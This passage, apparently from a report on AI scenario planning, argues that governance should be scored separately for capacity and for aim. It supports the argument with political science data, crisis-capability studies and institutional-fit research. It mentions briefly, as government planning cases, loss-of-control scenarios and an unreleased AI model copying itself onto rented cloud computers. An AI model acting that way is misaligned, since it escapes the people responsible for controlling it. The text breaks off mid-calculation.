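# Separating governance capacity from governance aim in AI scenario axes

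## How scenario builders turn AI governance into an axis

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict well. Scenario builders write several contrasting stories about how events could unfold and ask how a plan would fare in each. In scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), the stories often differ in governance, meaning the laws, regulators, treaties and company commitments that steer how people build and use AI. Scenario builders commonly describe governance on a scale from weak to strong.

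An invented example shows what that scale leaves out. Two countries, Arden and Belmar, have equally powerful AI regulators. Each employs 600 people, licenses every large AI model before release, and can inspect any developer or take a model off the market. Developers in both countries obey. Arden's regulator assigns most of its inspectors to models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Belmar's assigns most to copyright and faked images of politicians, and does that work well. Some years later, a developer applies in both countries to sell a model that gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Inspectors in Arden find the fault during licensing and block the release. Nobody in Belmar looks for it, so the model goes on sale and a small group uses it to start an outbreak. A scenario builder who had rated both countries from weak to strong the year before would have put them at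 the same point.

### What scenarios are for

A scenario set is a group of contrasting, plausible stories about the future, published together for testing plans. In *Defining scenario* (2018), Spaniol and Rowland reviewed the definitions in the research literature and found that scenarios come in sets whose members serve as meaningful alternatives to one another. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 studies of scenario practice, traces the term to the late 1950s. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, used it then to describe different states of the world in which a weapon or military strategy would have to work. The oil company Shell made the method famous in business in the 1970s.

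Planners still use scenarios as RAND did. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and colleagues, 2019), a guide for the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency PBL, compares testing a policy against scenarios to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel, with each scenario as a different wind. For instance, a rule that makes developers report very large training runs might work well in a future where only large models are dangerous but fail in one where small models are dangerous too. Planners look for a robust strategy, one that does well against its alternatives across many plausible futures.

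Forecasters, unlike scenario builders, estimate what will probably happen, often with a number that can be checked later. Their numbers for AI have been unreliable, and Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, cites this record as part of its case for scenario planning. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that its predictions only narrowly beat chance, although an earlier analysis of other AI questions was more favourable. In a separate tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and practised forecasters argue for months about existential risks, with incentives to persuade one another, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

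The estimates also move. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour came forward by 48 years, to 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite those figures in a RAND review of how people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They judge the field immature. It has no stock of resolved forecasts from which to learn who is well calibrated, its benchmarks wear out quickly, and nobody independent has validated its most influential models. (Language models did the primary drafting of the review; human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

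Sarma and colleagues advise building scenarios from forecasts. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and the paper wants officials to treat AGI the same way, choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and not yet adequately prepared for. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a projected timeline would change under a different diplomatic policy. They ask planners to name in advance the observations that would make them revise a scenario. One of their examples is an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, which would undercut the assumptions behind the slower timelines.

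A 2009 European Environment Agency review found little compelling evidence for the large claims that practitioners make about scenarios. Only one study it reviewed compared the performance of organisations that did and did not use them. That study found better profits among British IT consultancies that used scenarios and mixed results among water companies, but both findings were only correlations. No study had gone back to check whether scenario users ended up with more robust strategies. The review is too old to settle the matter for AI, but the case for using AI scenarios rests mostly on case studies and argument.

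### From a list of drivers to four stories

Most scenario builders derive their stories from two axes. In *The Current State of Scenario Development*, Bishop and colleagues (2007) complained that consultants had made this technique the default for all their work. It belongs to the "intuitive logics" tradition, which values tacit knowledge and gut feeling. *Bringing Back Intuition into Scenario Planning* (Metz and Sadler-Smith, 2026) still counts intuitive logics as a prominent method.

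*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) takes the eight stages of the standard procedure for building scenarios from Wright and Cairns. A finance ministry, for example, might use the procedure to test its AI spending plans against different ways the next ten years could go.

1. The team fixes the issue and the timescale.
2. Its members list driving forces, first alone and then as a group: chip prices, elections, the number of firms able to train the largest models, the AI regulator's budget, its legal powers, the dangers its staff worry about.
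3. They sort related forces into clusters and name each cluster. The last three items on the list would probably go together under "governance".
4. For each cluster they write down two extreme but plausible outcomes.
5. They rank the clusters by impact and by uncertainty. A factor that scores high on both is a critical uncertainty, and the team keeps the top two, factors A and B.
6. They draw each of the two as an axis, a scale between its contrasting outcomes.
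7. They cross the axes and note the broad features of the four resulting futures.
8. Small groups turn each future into a story, with events in order and an account of who does what and why.

If the ministry's team ends up with the speed of AI progress and the strength of regulation, its two-by-two might look like this.

| | Weak regulation | Strong regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | Firms set their own rules and there is time to correct mistakes | Rules arrive before the systems they cover |
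| **Fast AI progress** | New systems spread before any authority has examined them | Regulators struggle to keep pace but can halt a release |

The procedure includes a check on the choice of axes. If the team finds one of the four combinations of factors A and B implausible, the two are not independent, so the team merges them into one factor and uses a third factor, C, as the other axis.

None of these stages requires the team to reduce governance to its strength, but the third and fourth make it easy. Once the regulator's budget, powers and concerns are in one cluster, the team has to find two opposite outcomes for the whole cluster, and "weak" and "strong" are the obvious pair. That pair suits budget and powers but not concerns, which can be well or badly chosen at any budget, so the concerns tend to drop out of the axis at this point.

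Some designs use more than two factors. Dammers and colleagues usually keep the five to seven strongest driving forces, because each additional one adds more complexity than explanation. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through the combinations by hand at around four to six factors. Even five can be too many. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different paths of AI development. Their five factors had 486 possible combinations, so they took the factors one at a time, which saves labour but hides any effect that appears only when two factors combine. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations, and used morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of each factor, combines them all and removes the combinations judged inconsistent.

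### How groups use the axes

Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) studied whether a scenario team agrees on its axes before it writes, as handbooks describe. They attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research (later merged into PBL) and read the project's documents. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, the team held three incompatible views of its axes.

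At first the team treated the axes as a backbone, believing that these two driving forces really were the most important and that the scenarios should be built from them. The team then consulted stakeholders through a Delphi survey, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and answer again over several rounds. Most of the stakeholders' responses rejected the idea that two axes were enough. The team began to call the axes a scaffold, useful for running the workshops but to be removed once the stories were finished. Some members were unhappy with that and saw the axes as a foundation. They granted that no data had singled out these two axes, but thought readers should see them because they had shaped the stories. The team never resolved the disagreement, and it ended the project by publishing several documents that handled the axes in different ways.

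This single project cannot show how common such disagreement is, but it suggests caution in reading an axis on a published chart. If "strength of regulation" is a backbone, the scenario builders are claiming that strength is what matters most about regulation. If it is a scaffold, they found it useful for running a workshop, and leaving out what regulators aim at is a smaller fault. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that practitioners within the intuitive-logics school also interpret the supposedly standard matrix in two distinct ways, each with advantages and drawbacks.

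Other critics object to what the matrix leaves out. In *Scenarios*, Schultz, Crews and Lum report the complaint that it produces a "flatland" of futures in which nobody examines current ideologies closely. Postma and Liebl (2005), also covered in the European Environment Agency review, argue that scenario teams tend to discard paradoxical developments as inconsistent. A team that already thinks of strong regulation as the safe end of the scale could easily see a powerful regulator working hard on the wrong danger as such a paradox.

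The two-by-two still has the advantage of clarity. In an experiment, Groves and colleagues (2008) showed managers and officials at a Southern California water agency climate risks in three formats: traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and scenarios selected by computer analysis. Participants found the traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and to explain to decision-makers. They rated the computer-derived scenarios the most valuable for planning but the hardest to explain. Any proposal to add detail to a governance axis would likewise make it less clear.

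### The forms governance takes

AI scenario builders often call the factors that vary between scenarios "strategic parameters". Convergence Analysis takes the term from Matthijs Maas, who uses it for features of the world that largely determine which responses to advanced AI are necessary or workable. Examples include the time until transformative AI arrives and the difficulty of making AI systems safe. A parameter can be continuous or discrete, and it can be fixed for one actor but adjustable for another.

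Governance enters such lists in several forms, one of which is the strength of regulation. Roth and colleagues discuss a matrix of digital futures by Bodrožić and Adler in which one axis runs from "laissez-faire" to "proactive system-building" public policy. They object that this axis leaves out other possibilities, such as central planning. Another problem is that the "proactive" pole pairs an active state with a particular project, so a state that was just as active in building the wrong system would have no natural place on the axis.

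Another form is the degree of cooperation. Hua and Belfield ask whether the companies or states that develop AI compete or cooperate, and Kilian and colleagues include how far AI companies coordinate on safety standards. A third form records whether a treaty, an international body or a shared set of standards exists. None of these factors, as Convergence Analysis lists them, specifies which dangers the rules or the cooperation should address. States could sign a treaty that covers military drones but not biological misuse, and a scenario builder who recorded only that a treaty existed would miss that gap. The omission does less harm in a study of one named law. Hua and Belfield had already chosen competition law as their subject, so it was reasonable for them to ask only how well it could work.

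Governance is also awkward to put on an axis because the people who use the scenarios may control part of it. Dammers and colleagues reserve the term "driving force" for developments that the responsible policymakers can hardly influence. For a national ministry, they include higher-level policy, such as a global climate agreement. By the same reasoning, a foreign country's AI law is a driving force for a finance ministry, while the ministry's own spending plan is something it can test against the scenarios. A policy-free scenario leaves out the user's own response so that the user can test different ones. A team that puts "strong regulation" on an axis therefore has to say whose regulation it means.

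### Capacity, aim and reference objective

Arden and Belmar look the same on a weak-to-strong scale because they have the same governance capacity, which is the ability of institutions to make rules, learn what is happening and change the behaviour of those they govern. They differ in governance aim, which means the hazards, actors and beneficiaries that institutions direct that ability towards in practice. For example, if the law that created Belmar's regulator opens with a paragraph about biological weapons but the regulator's inspectors spend their days on copyright, the regulator's aim is copyright.

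Neither measure shows by itself that Belmar went wrong. A scenario builder also needs a reference objective, which is a stated goal for judging whether an aim is right or wrong. If the goal is to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI, Belmar is a capable but misaimed regime. If the goal is to protect elections from faked images, Arden is the misaimed one, even though the inspectors in both countries are doing the same work as before. People will disagree about which goal to use, and better forecasting will not necessarily settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

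The scenario builder also has to state the objective before writing the story. Otherwise any country that suffers a disaster will seem in hindsight to have had the wrong aim, even if it watched the right hazard and was unlucky.

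## Why one weak-to-strong scale hides two variables

Belmar's regulator would have scored well for strength, yet it failed to stop an outbreak. The argument behind that example has three steps.

1. Governance capacity and governance aim can vary separately. A government can enlarge a regulator without changing what its inspectors look for, or move the inspectors to another hazard without hiring anyone.
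2. The amount of danger a regime removes depends on both. A large inspectorate that never looks for pathogen risks will not find them. Neither will one that looks for nothing else but has no right to examine the models.
3. A rating of strength alone therefore cannot rank regimes by safety, unless their aims happen to be alike.

Strong regimes may still be safer on average. But strength alone does not settle which of two particular regimes is safer.

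### A worked example

Let a regime's capacity be the fraction of a hazard's risk that it would remove if it put all its effort into that hazard. Most regimes divide their effort, so a simple model multiplies capacity by the share that goes to the decisive hazard, meaning the one that matters for the reference objective:

risk removed = capacity × share of effort on the decisive hazard

Suppose the objective is to prevent mass-casualty misuse, and Belmar moves a tenth of its inspectors to biological weapons after its outbreak. Its capacity is 0.9, so it removes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the risk. A poorer neighbour, Corran, has few inspectors and can examine only some developers, so its capacity is 0.3. But Corran spends 0.8 of its effort on biological weapons, so it removes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the risk, more than two and a half times as much as Belmar despite its lower capacity.

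Corran comes out ahead because its share of effort is eight times Belmar's, while Belmar has only three times Corran's capacity. Belmar could overtake Corran without new staff or powers if it moved about 27 per cent of its effort to biological weapons.

These numbers are illustrative, and so is the choice to multiply them. Multiplying implies that the last inspector assigned to a hazard is as useful as the first. If the first few inspectors catch most of the obvious faults, a small share of a large regulator's effort removes more risk than multiplication implies. For example, if we use the square root of the share instead, Belmar removes about 0.28 of the risk and Corran about 0.27, which reverses their order. A hazard that only a large, expert regulator can detect would also favour Belmar.

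The three-step argument holds under any formula in which extra effort on the hazard removes extra risk. Under the square-root version, Corran leads again if Belmar's share falls to 5 per cent. Unlike strategic models of regulation, this model leaves out the possibility that badly aimed rules increase a danger.

### Scope and strength in political science

Political scientists have had similar trouble with the idea of a strong state. Francis Fukuyama complained in *The Missing Dimension of Stateness* (2004) that people used "strength" for what was really scope. He defined scope as the functions and goals a state takes on, and strength as its ability to plan, carry out policies and enforce laws.

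In *State-Building*, a talk about his book of the same name, Fukuyama (2004) explained how he drew the two as a matrix. The horizontal axis was a World Bank list of state functions, from minimal ones such as defence and property rights to ambitious ones such as industrial policy. The vertical axis was strength. He placed some countries roughly as follows.

| | Limited scope | Extensive scope |
|---|---|---|
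| **Strong institutions** | United States | Japan, France |
| **Weak institutions** | Sierra Leone, Liberia | Turkey, Brazil |

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, advisers in Washington urged developing countries to deregulate and privatise, which meant reducing the state's scope. Many governments lost strength in the process. Russia gave up central planning, and in the 1990s it could not collect income tax or control its mafias. New Zealand also deregulated, but it then put senior officials on contracts with strict performance criteria, and its administration improved. These two reforms look alike on a single scale from big state to small state.

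Fukuyama (2004) also cites Thailand in a newspaper article, *We Need to Build States that Are Failing*. Thailand opened its capital markets in the early 1990s before it had adequate banking regulation, and could not handle the inflow of money that led to its 1997 financial crisis.

Scope and strength are a precedent for splitting one scale into two, but scope differs from aim. Scope describes how much a state attempts, whether or not it attempts the right things. Arden's and Belmar's regulators have the same duties, and so the same scope, but different aims. If Belmar's regulator added AI diet advice to its duties, its scope would grow, but it would still miss the pathogen.

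An analyst can order states by scope, from minimal to ambitious, without deciding which is better, but ordering aims from bad to good requires a reference objective. Fukuyama also needed one to name the best corner of his matrix. He chose economic growth, and so preferred a state of limited scope with strong institutions. Someone who cared most about protecting people from poverty might have preferred the corner where he placed France, which combines broad scope with strong institutions.

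Fukuyama came closer to discussing aim when he observed in the talk that too many states are effective at jailing journalists but cannot issue visas or register businesses. His point was that strength varies from one function to another. The remark also suggests that aim affects capacity over time, because governments get better at what they practise. This complicates the worked example, because if Belmar's inspectors have spent ten years on copyright, moving a quarter of them to biological weapons work will not give Belmar a quarter of its usual effectiveness there.

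### Defining governance without its ends

Nine years later, Fukuyama made a distinction much closer to the one between capacity and aim. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. On this definition, the quality of governance depends on how well officials carry out the wishes of those who direct them, not on what those wishes are, so an authoritarian regime can be well governed and a democracy badly governed.

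Fukuyama's reason for this was methodological. Development specialists commonly held that democracy and good governance support each other. He regarded that as a theory to test, and nobody can test it if the definition of good governance already includes democracy. AI scenarios have the same problem if "strong governance" already means governance that targets the right danger, because a scenario in which strong governance leads to safety is then true by definition.

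Bo Rothstein, another political scientist, had pointed out that if governance is judged separately from its ends, ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards count as better governance than guards who take bribes. Fukuyama granted the difficulty but worried about where to stop once ends count. He asked whether the US military would then be a low-quality organisation because people disapproved of the invasion of Iraq. He set aside the question of whether a government's ends are good, partly because almost all governments share some goals, such as education, health and public safety, and for those it is enough to ask how well a government performs.

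Voeten (2013), in *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance*, found two recurring complaints in the published responses: that Fukuyama neglected governance by private actors, and that he had no account of what good governance should look like. A scenario builder can answer the second complaint by stating a reference objective separately from the measure of capacity.

Almost every government would agree that preventing an AI-assisted outbreak is desirable, but governments that share this aim can still differ in how many inspectors they assign to it.

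Fukuyama's 2013 paper pairs capacity with bureaucratic autonomy, meaning officials' freedom from detailed political instructions, rather than with aim. He argued that too little autonomy leaves officials unable to use their judgement, while too much lets them set their own goals. His examples of too much were Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second. Both had very able bureaucracies, especially in the armed forces, that took over foreign policy-making from political leaders. Both states had high capacity, and a rating of administrative quality would not have shown that political leaders had lost control over the choice of ends.

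### Whether capable governments also aim well

A defender of the single scale can accept all of this and reply that capacity and aim are correlated in practice, because able institutions collect information, notice their failures and correct them. On this view, a regulator with 600 good inspectors would soon discover that it was watching the wrong hazard, so an institution's strength would be a fair guide to its aim.

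Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2013), in *Political institutions, intertemporal cooperation, and the quality of public policies*, give a different theoretical argument for this reply. They model politics as a repeated game in which power passes between groups. If the groups can strike lasting bargains, each takes some account of the others' supporters, so policy serves a wider set of interests, and the groups have reason to invest in a competent bureaucracy. If they cannot, whoever holds power looks after its own side, and nobody invests much in abilities that a rival may misuse. The same political conditions would therefore improve both policy enforcement, which is close to capacity, and "public-regardedness", which is closer to aim. Public-regardedness is the extent to which policies promote general welfare rather than the interests of favoured groups.

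Cross-national data give the reply some support. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) combines 21 indicators, including tax revenue, the quality of the bureaucracy and the frequency of censuses, into a single estimate of state capacity for 177 countries between 1960 and 2015. Their appendix, *The State Capacity Dataset*, compares the estimate with measures of democracy and accountability. *State Capacity and Liberal Democracy* (Dolan, 2021) makes a similar comparison using different data. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

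| Source | State capacity compared with | Observations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Sigman | Legislature's control over resources | 7,407 country-years | 0.54 |
| Hanson and Sigman | Democracy (Polity2 index) | 8,162 country-years | 0.55 |
| Hanson and Sigman | Civil society participation | 8,249 country-years | 0.56 |
| Dolan | Liberal democracy | 157 countries | 0.89 |

Dolan's figure is the best evidence for a single scale, but part of it comes from overlap between his two indexes. Three of his components (limited government, the quality of market institutions and administrative capacity) correlate with one another at 0.90 or more, and Dolan found it hard to decide whether some of their ingredients belonged under capacity or democracy. The parts that do not overlap, such as personal freedom in one index and security from crime and war in the other, had much lower correlations.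 Hanson and Sigman tried to avoid this overlap by excluding indicators that also measure elections, accountability or corruption.

Similar overlaps affect other governance data. The World Bank publishes scores for six dimensions of governance, including government effectiveness and accountability. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, report that countries scoring high on one dimension tend to score high on the others, partly because many of the underlying sources contribute to more than one score. The World Bank team still keeps the scores separate because it considers a single index too broad to interpret.

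In *Good data on good government*, Dolan (2024) compared eight governance indexes across 153 countries and found that a single statistical factor accounted for nearly all the information in them. But his own capacity index includes governments' ability to set priorities and learn from mistakes. An index like that already assumes the defender's reply in how it measures capacity, so its correlation with good policy cannot be independent evidence for that reply.

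A more serious limitation is that none of these indexes measures aim. They measure how well a state performs and how much citizens can influence it, but not which hazards its regulators pursue. Accountability may improve aim, but it can also direct a regulator towards whatever worries voters most. Belmar could be a healthy democracy whose citizens are angry about faked images and have never thought about pathogens. Even public-regardedness would not distinguish the two countries, since protecting elections also serves the general public. The correlations are therefore indirect evidence of how capacity and aim are related, and the true correlation could be higher or lower.

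They also don't show that capacity improves anything else. *Digging deeper into state democracy nexus* reviews research in which scholars disagree about whether state capacity influences democracy or the reverse, and even about whether the influence is helpful.

This 2023 working paper used data from more than 160 countries since the Second World War and found strong support for the idea that an active civil society is a prerequisite for an impartial bureaucracy. If so, outside pressure helps produce capable institutions, and a regulator that is already capable may still need that pressure to correct its aim.

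Learning also requires feedback, and some public bodies get far more of it than others. In his 2004 talk, Fukuyama contrasted central banks with schools. A central bank makes few decisions and their effects are easy to monitor, so a bad one soon shows up as inflation. Schools make hundreds of thousands of decisions, and nobody can measure the results well. Results are even harder to judge for a regulator that guards against mass-casualty misuse, because a year without an attack looks the same whether its inspectors prevented one or nobody tried. Belmar's regulator could keep getting better at detecting faked images, where it sees its mistakes every week, while learning nothing about pathogens until an outbreak.

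### Why correlated variables may still need two axes

Even a high correlation leaves many exceptions. If two measures follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.55, about 31 per cent of the countries in the upper half for one measure fall in the lower half for the other. At a correlation of 0.89, the share is still about 15 per cent, or roughly a dozen of the countries in the upper half of a list of 157.

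Exceptions are easy to find when the second measure is democracy. In Dolan's 2024 comparison, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar ranked 9th, 27th and 28th of 153 countries for state capacity, and all three scored below the world average for personal freedom and democratic procedure. China ranked 46th for capacity and 119th for liberal democracy. Dolan also noted that a government could earn a high capacity score by efficiently carrying out ethnic cleansing.

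Exceptions to the usual pattern matter especially to scenario builders because they help planners see where a policy would fail. Correlation alone is no reason to merge two factors into one axis, since an uncommon combination can still be plausible. For example, a regulator could be well run but have the wrong priorities, and a plan that relies on regulators should be able to cope with that.

### When one scale is good enough

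Capacity alone seems to fit fairly well on one axis. Hanson and Sigman distinguished three kinds of capacity, the ability to raise revenue, to keep order and to administer, and tested whether their data supported separate scores. Only the model with a single dimension gave consistent results, and they concluded that the three kinds reinforce one another. Their test doesn't tell us about aim, because they defined capacity to exclude political priorities.

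A single scale can also represent both variables when all the regimes compared have the same aim, as in Hua and Belfield's study of a single law.

Differences in aim may matter little if the gap in capacity is large enough. Suppose Corran's capacity were 0.05 instead of 0.3. Even if it spent all its effort on biological weapons, it would remove only 0.05 of the risk, and Belmar would do better with a share of 6 per cent. In the simple model, ranking regimes by strength gives the right order unless the weaker regime's advantage in aim, as a ratio, exceeds its disadvantage in capacity. A scenario builder comparing functioning regulators with almost none can therefore often use one scale safely.

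The best practical argument for a single scale is that aim can change faster than capacity. Fukuyama warned that a state cannot raise its capacity easily or quickly, whereas a minister can reassign inspectors in weeks. If a danger gives plenty of warning and the inspectors' skills transfer, the country with more capacity can correct its aim in time, and capacity is the scarcer resource. Faked images of politicians might be a danger of that kind. But an engineered pathogen might give no warning before the first cases, and then what the inspectors are assigned to that day matters as much as how many there are.

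## How to score capacity and aim separately

A regulator may let a dangerous model through because it has too few inspectors or because its inspectors are busy with something else. To tell these failures apart, a scenario builder needs evidence of what the regulator could do if its leaders ordered it (capacity) and of what its staff do on an ordinary working day (aim).

### Five components of capacity

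A scorer can give each component a mark from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on something an outsider could check.

| Component | What the regulator needs | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Power to demand documents, inspect developers and halt a release | How many of these powers the law grants |
| Expertise | Staff who understand the systems they judge | Whether staff can repeat a developer's safety test without the developer's help |
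| Access to information | Knowledge of what developers are building and what has gone wrong | Share of the largest models that the regulator tested before release |
| Enforcement | Ability to make its decisions stick | Share of its orders that developers obeyed by the deadline |
| Reach across borders | Influence over developers and computers abroad | Whether a foreign developer has complied with an order, or a foreign regulator has shared evidence |

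The same components apply to private bodies. Under one proposal, governments would license independent organisations to check that AI systems meet safety goals. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, points out that these verifiers would need access to developers' systems, authority to compel disclosure and the power to withdraw a certificate. The firms being assessed would also pay the verifiers, which would give the verifiers a reason to enforce less strictly.

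None of the indicators in the table mentions a hazard. If "has a biosecurity team" counted towards expertise, a regulator could raise its capacity score just by adopting the scorer's preferred aim, and the two scores would overlap as Dolan's indexes of capacity and democracy did. Expertise is the hardest component to keep neutral, because a specialist in faked video cannot evaluate a virus. A workable rule is to count the experts the regulator could put to work on a hazard within a few months, whatever they are doing now.

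### What an AI crisis would demand of a government

Defence and homeland security planners often use capability-based planning, which means listing what a government must be able to do across many possible threats instead of preparing for the most likely one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI. They define a capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use. Citing Fukuyama, they reserve "capacity" for what a particular government has.

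One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners would ask who could detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers could force the cloud company to shut it down.

Mengesha and colleagues collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they chose three two-way axes, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios in all eight combinations. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether the scenario created a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

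The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, at most twice each, so the results mainly illustrate the method. It judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. It measured the gap between what a crisis demands and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions can handle more of the response.

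How a scorer should combine the five capacity marks depends on whether the response to a hazard needs every component. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. Biological scenarios had few such capabilities. A regulator with four 3s and a 0 averages 2.4, but if the 0 is for enforcement and the response needs every component, the regulator may be unable to do anything useful. The lowest mark is then a better summary than the average. For other hazards, the scorer can show all five marks.

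The method does not measure aim, because raters decide when a capability would come into use by imagining a "good-faith government" that knows when to deploy it and agrees to do so. Belmar's regulator could therefore rate well because it had the powers and staff, even though it never looked for pathogens.

Aim can still affect a capacity score through the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism. A state that measured itself against that list could have scored well while neglecting other emergencies.

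### A panel that agreed on enforcement and split over risks

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the future of European AI governance. They used a Policy Delphi, a type of Delphi survey designed to bring out the range of opinion rather than build consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, EU policymakers, or staff at think tanks and NGOs. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

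The researchers used the first round to find the main disagreements and the second to ask about concrete policies. Unusually for a Delphi study, they let new experts join for the second round and told the panel only the general findings of the first. The results are therefore more like those of two linked surveys than those of a group refining its answers.

In the second round, 18 panellists rated what would keep the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, useful as the technology changes. The maximum score was 90.

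| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Enforcement resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 80 |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 71 |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology | 65 |
| Regulating according to risk | 65 |
| Setting standards with industry | 64 |
| National test environments for new systems | 61 |

The panel thus ranked the means to enforce the law above the details of its scope. Several panellists criticised weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which shows that legal authority does not guarantee enforcement. Another panellist complained that AI developers in Britain had promised early access for testing but had not provided it. A regulator in that position may have experts but lacks the authority to get them the information they need.

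Opinion on aim was more divided. In the first round, each of the 22 panellists could pick up to three prominent risks to democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, 10 disinformation, 9 discrimination and 5 the safety and security of advanced systems. Their comments showed a split between those worried about near-term social harms and those worried about humanity's long-term survival. The limit of three choices made some spread inevitable, and a panel with more engineers from AI companies might have ranked the risks differently. Such a panel might also have been less hostile to industry self-regulation, which 80 per cent of this one opposed as a continuing basis for policy.

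### Four components of aim

Aim has four components, and a regulator can get one right while missing another.

| Component | Indicator | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the danger that takes up the effort | Staff hours spent on each danger | A regulator meant to prevent AI-assisted outbreaks spends its days on faked images |
| Regulated actor: the people or firms the rules bind | Who receives inspections and penalties | Licensing binds law-abiding developers while attackers download a model from abroad |
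| Measured proxy: the number or category that stands in for danger | What triggers a duty or closes a case | The rules cover only models trained with huge computing power, and a small model proves just as dangerous |
| Beneficiary: the people who gain in practice | Who obtains protection, compensation or exemptions | A safety licence costs so much that it mainly protects the largest developers from competitors |

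Errors about actors and proxies are easy to make with AI because so many firms handle a system before it reaches its users. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that badly drawn rules could make the developer of a general model responsible for dangers in uses it cannot foresee. They also doubt categories such as "high-risk" insurance. An insurer may use AI to decide claims, which can do serious harm, or to read scanned forms, which rarely does, and a rule for the whole industry treats both alike. Stout similarly considers the existence of a powerful model a poor proxy to use as a trigger for regulation, because he thinks the danger usually comes from particular capabilities and the conditions under which people can use them.

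The scorer also has to decide how narrowly to define a hazard. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Britain therefore aimed at the right hazard if the scorer defines it as "a pandemic", but not if the scorer defines it as "a disease that spreads before people feel ill".

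### Institutional fit

Environmental researchers have studied similar mismatches since the 1990s under the name "institutional fit", the idea that an institution works only if its rules match the main features of the problem. *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions* (Folke, Pritchard and colleagues, 2007) republished an influential background paper on fit that they wrote ten years earlier.

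Young (2002), in *Matching institutions and ecosystems*, describes several kinds of misfit. Some water laws entitle each user to a fixed quantity every year, so in a dry year users can together claim more than the river holds. Young's remedy is to give each user a percentage of the flow. The fixed-quantity laws cover the right river and users, but they rely on a bad proxy for how much water the river can spare.

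Misfits can also benefit someone. In the nineteenth century, leaders in the western territories of the United States wanted enough settlers to qualify for statehood, which would open high offices to these leaders. They promoted systems of land ownership that did not suit the dry climate and defended these systems with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow". In this report's terms, the leaders chose themselves as the beneficiaries.

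A rule that fits at first can stop fitting, so a score for aim needs a date. Fishing rules in the North Atlantic worked well enough until the arrival of trawlers that could stay at sea for long periods. A rule for AI models above a certain amount of training computation could similarly become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less computation. Young recommends monitoring, and clauses that force the parties to renegotiate every few years.

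Fit is broader than aim, though. Young notes that an agreement to protect salmon will fail if it leaves out a country on their migration route. The members may be protecting the right fish by the right methods but have no authority over that country's boats. A scorer should count this lack of reach across borders under capacity.

Farrell and Thiel (2013), in *Nudging Evolution?*, conclude from a collection of studies that institutional fit is "inescapably normative". Researchers who judge fit must specify "to what end" and "for whom". For example, a fishing quota could suit a company that wants steady catches for its large ships but ruin villages that fish from small boats, so whether the quota fits depends on whose livelihood it should protect.

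### A formula for effectiveness

Once a scorer has chosen an end, it is possible to ask how far an institution has moved the world towards it. Helm and Sprinz (1999) developed a score for environmental agreements:

E = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

"Actual" is what happened under the agreement, "no-regime" is what would have happened without it, and "optimum" is what a perfect agreement would have achieved. E is normally between 0 (the agreement changed nothing) and 1 (it achieved everything possible).

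Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to a 1985 protocol on sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Countries that signed it promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Across the 25 European countries in the study, emissions fell by 49 per cent. The estimates were 41 per cent without the agreement and 62 per cent with a perfect one, so:

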